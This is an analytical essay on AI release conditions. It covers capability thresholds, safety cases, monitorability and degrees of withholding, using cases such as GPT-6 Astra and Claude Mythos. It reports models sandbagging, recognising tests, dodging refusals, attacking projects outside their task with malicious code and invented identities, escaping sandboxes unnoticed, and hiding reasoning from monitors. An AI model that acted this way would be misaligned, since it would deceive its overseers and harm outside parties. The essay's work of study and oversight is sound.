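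METR later had much deeper access when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and the range ran from well below it to well above it.

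Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. According to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter themselves. Even the people who saw this evidence thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

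### Why absence is harder to show

Completing a task once without cheating proves that an agent can do it, but an agent that fails may still succeed with different tools or instructions, or with more time. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They might give the agent better software, correct a misunderstanding that makes it stop early, allow it more computing power or train it further on similar tasks. METR first tries different set-ups on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the best one on the full test. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

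Attackers can keep improving their set-up for much longer than testers can. A system's failure on a test is therefore convincing evidence that it is below the threshold only if the testers tried at least as hard as a determined attacker would. Outsiders can judge this only if the developer publishes what the testers did.

Tests can also miss rare successes. Suppose the invented company's agent takes over a mock network in 1% of attempts. If the testers give it 20 attempts, they have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no successes. A gang that could afford 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, testers who see no success in n independent attempts can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below 3/n, so they would need about 300 failures in a row to show that it is below 1%. At $168 an attempt, that would cost about $50,000, which is a small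 sum for a frontier developer. The result would still apply only to the set-up they used.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes the agent is trying to succeed. A model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately perform worse (sandbagging).

Models often recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. In February 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model made such remarks so often.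 Counts of these remarks may underestimate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

Deliberate underperformance seems to be much rarer, but researchers know less about it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, which include failing a test on purpose, in 13% of runs. They had designed the scenarios to tempt the model, so the rate in ordinary tests is probably far lower. Further training cut the rate in these scenarios to 0.4%, but it also made the model more likely to recognise a test, which may explain part of the improvement. The agents in OpenAI's July tests also tried to deceive the scorer, but they did so to get better marks.

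Testers cannot reliably catch a model that hides its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training an underperforming model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved models that had hidden nothing. This is a serious flaw in a test for deliberate underperformance, but a much smaller problem for a threshold test, which only has to find the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

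Evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a bigger problem when the threshold concerns how the agent behaves than when it concerns what the agent can do. More training can reveal a hidden skill, but good behaviour in a test the agent has recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### What a reassuring result is worth

How much a developer should trust a reassuring result depends on how likely the model was to be over the threshold before the test. Suppose the invented company puts this chance at 20%, and the test misses 10% of agents over the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those below it.

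Out of 1,000 agents in this position, 200 would be over the threshold, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would correctly clear 720 of the other 800. Of the 740 agents cleared in total, 20, or 2.7%, would actually be over the threshold. Alarms would be less reliable, since 80 of the 260, or 31%, would be false.

If agents over the threshold hide their ability, the test might miss half of them. It would then clear 100 agents that are over the threshold and the same 720 that are not, so the chance that a cleared agent is over the threshold would rise to 100 in 820, or 12%.

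Repeating the test helps only if the second result can differ from the first. If agents don't hide their ability and the test's errors are independent, a second reassuring result would reduce the chance that the agent has crossed the threshold from 2.7% to about 0.3%. An agent that hides its ability in the first test will probably hide it in the second, so the chance would stay near 12%. The company would do better to spend its money on a different kind of evidence, such as further training or an examination of the model's internal workings.

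### Growth between tests

Test results also go out of date. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and the company tests every three. Capability then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between tests. A model just below the limit today could be nearly 68% over it by the next test, so the company should set its warning level at 1 ÷ 1.68, or about 59% of the limit.

If the limit were a time horizon of 20 hours, the alarm would be set at about 12 hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from less than 6 hours to more than 60. A cautious company would set the alarm lower to allow for errors of this size. If it instead tested every month and allowed only for growth between tests, it could set the alarm at 84% of the limit, or about 17 hours, and hold back fewer harmless models.

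The calculation depends on a growth rate that may be wrong. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A company that relied on the first figure and tested every three months would have set its alarm at 77% of the limit. At the faster rate, a model just below that level would have been 20% over the limit by the next test.

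Progress can also come in jumps. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and the next model AISI reported on succeeded in every finished run. An alarm based on average growth would not have warned of this jump, so a developer also has to test each new model during training and before anyone uses it.

### Letting doubt trigger the rule

Supporters of capability thresholds reply that the rule should apply whenever a developer is unsure whether its system has crossed the threshold, as it did for Anthropic in biology and for OpenAI with Astra in August 2026. A developer that tests carelessly then has to withhold its model until it has tested properly.

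Demanding more evidence of safety also leads developers to hold back more systems that were safe to release. In the example with 1,000 honest agents, the company could require two independent reassuring results instead of one. It would then wrongly clear 2 dangerous agents instead of 20, but hold back 152 harmless agents instead of 80. That is four more harmless agents withheld for every extra dangerous one caught. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the harm would be catastrophic and the delay is a few weeks, but not if the harm is moderate and the delay is indefinite.

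Releases could be delayed indefinitely, because doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold becomes normal as models improve. Once every new model can do the tasks in the quick tests and the slower tests finish too late, no developer can rule out that its model has crossed. The threshold then covers all new frontier models and no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the rule requires. When Anthropic could not rule out that its models had crossed its biology threshold, it added filters, tightened security and kept selling the models, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It warns that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but "we cannot rule it out" turned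 out to be a weak argument for asking them to accept the same burdens.

Doubt therefore works best as a trigger if the developer says in advance what evidence would remove it. The invented company could let outside testers choose their own tools and train the agent further, and promise to release it if they fail to get the agent to take over a mock hospital network in 300 attempts. If they succeed even once, the company knows the agent can do it and then has to find out whether the safeguards can stop it.

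## What it would mean for controls to be understood

How long a developer withholds an agent depends on the release condition. "Until its controls are understood" could mean that:

- the developer has put safeguards in place;
- testers have attacked the safeguards, and the safeguards have held; or
- people know why the system behaves as it does and can predict what it will do in new settings.

A condition that requires only that safeguards be in place is nearly worthless, because a developer could meet it by switching on a monitor that catches nothing. The invented company's condition requires tests, in which outside specialists have four weeks to try to defeat the safeguards. Requiring developers to predict how well safeguards will work is much more demanding, because the predictions must also hold for attacks and tasks that nobody thought to test.

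### Tested but not predictable

A system can have safeguards, do well in tests and still behave in ways that nobody predicted. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with the company's highest rating for cyber danger. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), software monitors everything the model does with tools, both inside the company and in its products.

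Astra also did well in most of OpenAI's tests. In one, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the assigned task. With both models at maximum effort and without their cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, after an automatic reviewer refused the agent permission to do something, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote this test after Astra's training had ended, so the training could not have targeted it.

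AISI then gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked software projects unrelated to its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In some of these runs, it wrote malicious code for the projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. Someone who knew only that Astra had never used OpenAI's planted shortcut would probably not have predicted a 12% rate.

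No real system was at risk in AISI's test, and Astra often reasoned that the setting might be fake, so it may behave better when it believes the consequences are real. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their task. The test also measured what the model tried to do, not whether OpenAI's monitors would have stopped it, so it does not show that Astra's safeguards fail. It does show that Astra's good results in one setting were a poor guide to its behavior in another.

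Safeguards rarely stop every attack, so a claim that one held needs to include how often it failed. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. A developer could accurately describe this as a large improvement or as a safeguard that fails about one time in twelve.

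### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries already rely on them. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A developer begins with a claim that is specific enough to be shown wrong. It then breaks the claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Finally, it lists the doubts that could defeat the argument and says how much each would weaken it. Reviewers can then challenge a particular step instead of debating whether the system feels safe.

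*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make that a system is safe into four kinds. The simplest is that the system is unable to cause the harm. This argument is the first to fail as capability grows, and a capability threshold marks roughly the point where that happens. If a developer can no longer rule out that its agent could take over a hospital network, it needs a different reason to believe that the agent won't.

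The developer can instead argue that it has contained the system with measures such as sandboxes, limited permissions and monitors. Containment can work even if the agent would do harm given the chance. But it weakens as agents get better at finding flaws, as the July escape from OpenAI's tested sandboxes showed.

A third argument is that the system is trustworthy and would not cause the harm even if it could. More capable systems are not necessarily less trustworthy, and Astra behaved better than its weaker predecessor in most tests. But evidence of trustworthiness gets weaker as capability grows, because a more capable model is more likely to recognise a test and better able to control what it reveals.

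The last argument is that trusted AI advisers vouch for the system. This argument could become stronger as the advisers improve, and it may be the only option if AI work becomes too complicated for people to check. But someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy, which brings back the previous problem. Developers already rely on AI for part of this work. In many of its tests of how easily monitors could catch Astra, OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

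### A case for a coding agent

A hypothetical company wants to sell an agent that repairs customers' software. The agent runs on the company's own servers, and customers will give it about ten million tasks in the first year. The company claims that there is at most a 10% chance that the agent will seriously damage an outsider's computers that year.

It argues that such damage would require three failures: the agent attempts an attack, gets out of its sandbox and evades the monitor.

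- **Attempts.** The agent attacked nothing in 300,000 test tasks. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the company expects an attack in at most one task in 100,000, or 100 a year.
- **Sandbox.** Specialists ordered the agent to break out 300 times, and it failed every time. At most 1% of attempts should therefore succeed, which leaves one escape a year.
- **Monitor.** The monitor caught 90% of the attacks that testers planted, which leaves 0.1 damaging attacks a year, or about a 10% chance of one.

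The low rate of attempts is evidence that the agent is trustworthy, while the sandbox and monitor serve to contain it. The company does not argue that the agent cannot do harm, because an agent that can repair software can usually also damage it.

The most serious doubt is that the sandbox and the monitor may fail together. An agent capable of escaping the sandbox may also be better than average at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor catches only half of the agents that escape, the company should expect 0.5 damaging attacks a year, which is about a 39% chance of at least one, and its claim fails. The company could still argue for a smaller release, since a limit of two million tasks would bring the expected number back to 0.1. The reviewers would also have to ask whether customers' tasks resemble the test tasks, and whether the agent behaved well only because it recognised them as tests.

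### How strong the case must be

A safety case still leaves open how much evidence is enough. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" at each capability threshold. What the argument must show depends on the danger. For the risk that AI systems commit sabotage, Anthropic thinks the case can at first be fairly simple and based mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the systems are not inclined to deceive people.

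Anthropic sets its strictest requirements for AI that can automate research. Such systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic calls for "very high evidentiary standards" and a careful check for manipulated evidence. Requiring more as capabilities grow is sensible, but the policy gives no numbers, and Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the company's own risk analysis is adequate.

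OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its 2025 framework gives examples of what a developer could try to show about a model that might act against people's wishes, including that it cannot do the harm, that it applies human values even in new settings, or that people can oversee it reliably. These overlap heavily with Clymer and colleagues' first three arguments. OpenAI's standard is more binding than Anthropic's recommendation to the industry because it is a commitment about OpenAI's own models, but "sufficiently" is no more exact than "strong".

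OpenAI's reasoning about Astra shows the weakness of such words. The company says it was confident in releasing the model, despite the problems with monitoring, because Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. But Sol helped attack another company, so doing better than Sol doesn't establish that Astra's remaining risk is low enough.

In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on work by OpenAI's staff, monitors flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. The misconduct included using a password-like token that the user had not authorised. At Astra's rate, ten million similar tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags. Most would be far from catastrophic, and OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from what customers do. But anyone making a safety case would have to explain why that many flags would be acceptable, and the fact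 that Astra was flagged less often than Sol does not explain it.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

Containing an agent depends heavily on seeing what it is doing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Usually, another AI model reviews the agent's actions and its written reasoning (its chain of thought).

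Monitoring an agent's reasoning is most useful when its actions look innocent. Deleting a database is visibly harmful, but deliberately poor safety research looks much like an honest mistake. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the monitoring of reasoning promising but imperfect. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

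With Astra, this source of evidence became noticeably weaker.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions in a separate test (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems it could solve half the time without written reasoning, in human working time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
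| Deliberate underperformance caught by a monitor reading only the reasoning, when the model had orders to hide it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

A model that can control its reasoning could leave out anything that would expose it, and one that can solve hard problems without written reasoning may leave monitors little to read. Neither ability proves that a model hides anything, and AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. AISI also had limited time, and some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data.

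OpenAI tested monitors directly. When nobody asked Astra to hide anything, monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything, as OpenAI's product monitors do, generally did worse.

Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI ordered Astra to avoid detection. In one important exception, OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't order it to avoid detection. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

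OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so harmful work that requires a lot of thought should still leave traces. Deliberate underperformance is the clearest gap, and OpenAI concludes that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a seesaw in which models may be becoming safer but also harder to monitor. These trends are hard to separate because OpenAI judged misconduct in its 54,218 simulated tasks by reading the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may reflect missing evidence instead of better behaviour. However, tests that scored the models' actions also showed large improvements. For example, Sol tried to get around warnings and access restrictions in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Astra probably behaves better than Sol,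 but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

AISI's December report found the same trend across several companies' models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) adds that "Alignment is not solved", so people need to be able to track what agents do.

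*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives some of the report's figures. AISI now estimates that Astra, without writing down its reasoning, can solve maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for earlier models. These figures differ from those in the system card, but both sets show a roughly seven- to ninefold increase.

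AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, while earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

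OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models reason better without writing anything down when their first stage of training makes them better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to a model's internal design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, can give it more control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models produced. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

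A developer could try to change its rewards or training data, but it can hardly give up better text prediction, which is a large part of what makes a model capable. The loss of monitorability therefore seems partly a result of making models more capable, and not only a mistake to correct. OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, so this loss is a serious problem for its own approach. The company is studying alternatives, such as monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words.

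OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new settings. That could serve as a release condition, but OpenAI did not say what the limit is. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, take the firmer position that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers quickly tightened their barriers after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. For example, if a coding agent's monitor became half as good, the company would have to change the agent's safety case even if the sandbox were as strong as ever.

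### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of release conditions often compare AI with industries in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, such as the drug industry. Under an American law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her objections kept it off the American market, and it turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Since 1962, a company has had to show in controlled trials that a new drug works and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

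The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although scientists still debate its mechanism. Clinical trials let doctors predict roughly what a drug will do because future patients resemble the people who took part. This suggests that a release condition for AI should require reliable predictions of what the model will do, and treat an explanation of its inner workings as one way to get them.

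But a drug is much easier to predict than an agent. Customers can give an agent new tools, and an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Drugs also harm mainly the people who take them, whereas OpenAI's tests affected Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. And a drug trial can take years, by which time an AI model may be several generations out of date.

Aircraft certification comes closer to requiring understanding. For large airliners, regulators expect any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can't show this with test flights, because they would need about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft needs only one of three independent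 systems, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

AI developers cannot yet copy this method. Unlike a faulty pump, an agent may look for gaps in the sandbox and the monitor together, so nobody can assume that those safeguards fail independently. Engineers also know from long experience how often pumps fail, but no one has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

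Even a strict standard can fail if the company does much of the checking. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. AI developers have more freedom than Boeing did, because they also write the standard. AISI is working on common practices that could eventually inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

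### Whether any developer could meet the condition

Critics object that nobody will ever fully understand a capable agent, so a rule that withholds agents until they are understood is a permanent ban. They are right if the rule requires a complete explanation. Nobody can trace most of a large model's behaviour to the billions of numbers inside it, and developers have usually replaced a model by the time researchers have learned something about it. Models' written reasoning, one of the best sources of evidence, is becoming less informative. A determined opponent of AI could also always find one more thing that nobody can explain.

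The rule's supporters can reply that a release condition should name the evidence in advance and ask for nothing further once the developer has provided it. The company with the coding agent, for example, could publish the following condition before it trains the agent:

- After training ends, outside testers design ten kinds of task that the company has never seen. The company predicts the highest rate of unauthorised actions for each, and no prediction may exceed 0.1%. The agent has to stay within all ten.
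- The testers plant 59 attacks, and the monitor has to catch every one. They can then be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks like these.
- The testers publish their decision within 30 days.

The 0.1% limit stops the company from passing by correctly predicting terrible behaviour. If the agent does worse than predicted, the company has learned that it doesn't understand the agent well enough, and it has a specific failure to investigate. It can then try again with ten new kinds of task. The test doesn't require anyone to explain the whole model, and opponents cannot add demands at the last minute.

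Conditions like this can go out of date because the evidence they rely on can become less meaningful. If a condition from 2025 had required a monitor to find nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning, a model could pass it today by writing down less of its reasoning. The condition therefore has to test the evidence too, which is the purpose of the planted attacks. It should also specify what happens if the monitor becomes too weak. For example, it could require the developer to withhold the agent until the developer has another method that catches as many attacks.

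It may be many years before any developer can meet a reasonable condition for releasing the most dangerous systems. The rule would then effectively ban those systems, and its supporters should defend it as a ban, not as a short delay. They can avoid banning less dangerous agents by requiring less evidence when less is at stake. If the worst a coding agent could plausibly do is damage its own customers' files, tested safeguards and reliable backups might be enough. If it could shut down hospitals, the developer should also have to predict how it will behave in settings it has never encountered.

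## What withholding means in practice

A developer that has not met its release condition still has to decide how much to hold back. It can stop training the agent or sell it to everyone with a few functions switched off. OpenAI did both with the same model over the summer of 2026. The term "withheld" is therefore unclear unless the developer explains what it is withholding and from whom.

### Seven degrees of withholding

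The options run from the strictest to the loosest.

| What the developer does | Harm this prevents | Harm this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stops training the model | New dangerous abilities, and accidents during training | Theft or misuse of versions it has already saved |
| Bars use inside the company | Accidents and sabotage in the company's own systems | Theft of the stored model |
| Lets staff use the model, but not to build the next one | A sudden speed-up in AI development, or a successor that the model has tampered with | Accidents and sabotage in all other internal work |
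| Gives access to vetted testers | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by a tester, or by someone who takes over a tester's account |
| Opens the model to the public with some functions blocked | Easy misuse of the blocked functions | Misuse by people who get round the blocks, and the agent's own mistakes in permitted work |
| Opens the whole model to the public | Changes to the model itself, such as training away its refusals | Most misuse, until the developer notices and closes the account |
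| Publishes the weights | None | Every kind of misuse, with no way to withdraw the model |

The remaining harms add up further down the table, because a company that sells a model to the public normally uses it internally too.

A developer can reverse most of these decisions as long as the model runs only on the developer's computers. It can restart a training run, close a tester's account or switch off a function. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, and people who download them can remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

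Vetted access carries the same risk if the testers receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. If the researchers had instead used the model on Meta's servers, they could have leaked only its answers.

Using a model to build its successor is also hard to undo. Suppose an agent writes a tenth of the code and training data for the next model, and testers later discover that the agent sometimes sabotages its work. The developer would have to find every affected part, or discard the successor and start again. If the agent had only answered staff emails, the developer could switch it off and check the emails.

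A developer has to run a model to test its safeguards, so it cannot bar all internal use and still make progress towards meeting its condition for release. A rule against internal use therefore needs an exception for safety tests. Those tests need strict controls, because the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs, but withheld the full model. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It published only a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

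OpenAI had set no threshold or condition for release. It used the months between releases to look for misuse and to let outside researchers study the smaller versions. In a survey at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next-largest version's 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but in November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

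By then the delay offered little protection, because two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own copy of the full model in August. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

The feared flood of fake text from GPT-2 did not come in 2019, and people now often cite the model as a false alarm. This is weak evidence about today's agents, because GPT-2 could only write text and often became incoherent. OpenAI sensibly released the smallest version first, but it published the weights at every stage, so it could not have withdrawn any version if researchers had found serious misuse.

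### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It did not put the model on general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain important software. Their task was to find and repair flaws before attackers got similar models.

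Anthropic's threshold policy did not require the company to restrict the model, because the policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. The company itself decided when to impose the restrictions and could lift them whenever it chose.

Starting with large companies made sense because a fix to one of their products protects millions of customers, but it did less for a hospital group that writes some of its own software. A week later, OpenAI used this limitation to promote its own security model, which it presented as offering broader access for verified defenders, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*.

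A larger group of approved organisations finds more flaws, but each one adds another account that criminals could take over. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of its access. The chance that at least one loses control in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A developer that widens access therefore has to rely less on vetting and more on monitoring what approved users do.

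Project Glasswing was still running seven months later. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the project gives vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google has begun a similar program, Fairwind, which offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

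OpenAI applied a written threshold to GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to sell. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, which roughly means a model can break into well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

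| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new controls |
| 10 August | Expanded Daybreak, its access programme for security professionals |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
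| 3 September | Released Astra with advanced cyber functions blocked |
| 5 November | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers |

#### What stopped in August

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, tight limits on tools and network access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks were still paused, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models.

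OpenAI also restricted its own staff. A new version of Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before anyone could use it internally as a coding agent, and the company allowed only limited use at first.

#### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, standard tools, up to 64 helper agents, and a goal. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

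After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. The outside testers at Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

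#### The safeguards

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company had prepared for people misusing Astra and for an agent attacking something without orders.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In a test with difficult cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would still be poor protection on its own, because an attacker who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance that at least one worked, if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

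OpenAI therefore added more safeguards. Software monitors patterns inside the model as it writes and, if they look dangerous, pauses the answer while another check decides whether to block it. Accounts that seem risky get stricter refusals. Four outside companies attacked these safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company says it added protections against them.

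A monitor guards against unauthorised actions by reading Astra's reasoning and actions, and it can stop a task. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step before it happens, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. When outside programmers connect to Astra in certain ways, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the agent automatically.

#### What the public could not use

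Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the public model as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked from functions such as creating exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws. To measure the blocks' effect, OpenAI gave the same tasks to the public version and to Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders.

The ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, the ordinary version completed 7.4% and the Daybreak Blue version 76.9%. The Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, many of which the programme is not meant to allow.

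OpenAI was therefore selling a model with the dangerous ability intact and relying on safeguards to keep the public from using it. Anyone who got around the safeguards, or got hold of a vetted account, could use that ability, so vetting is part of the release condition. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and plans to expand access in stages. Individuals have to verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

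#### GPT-6 Cyber

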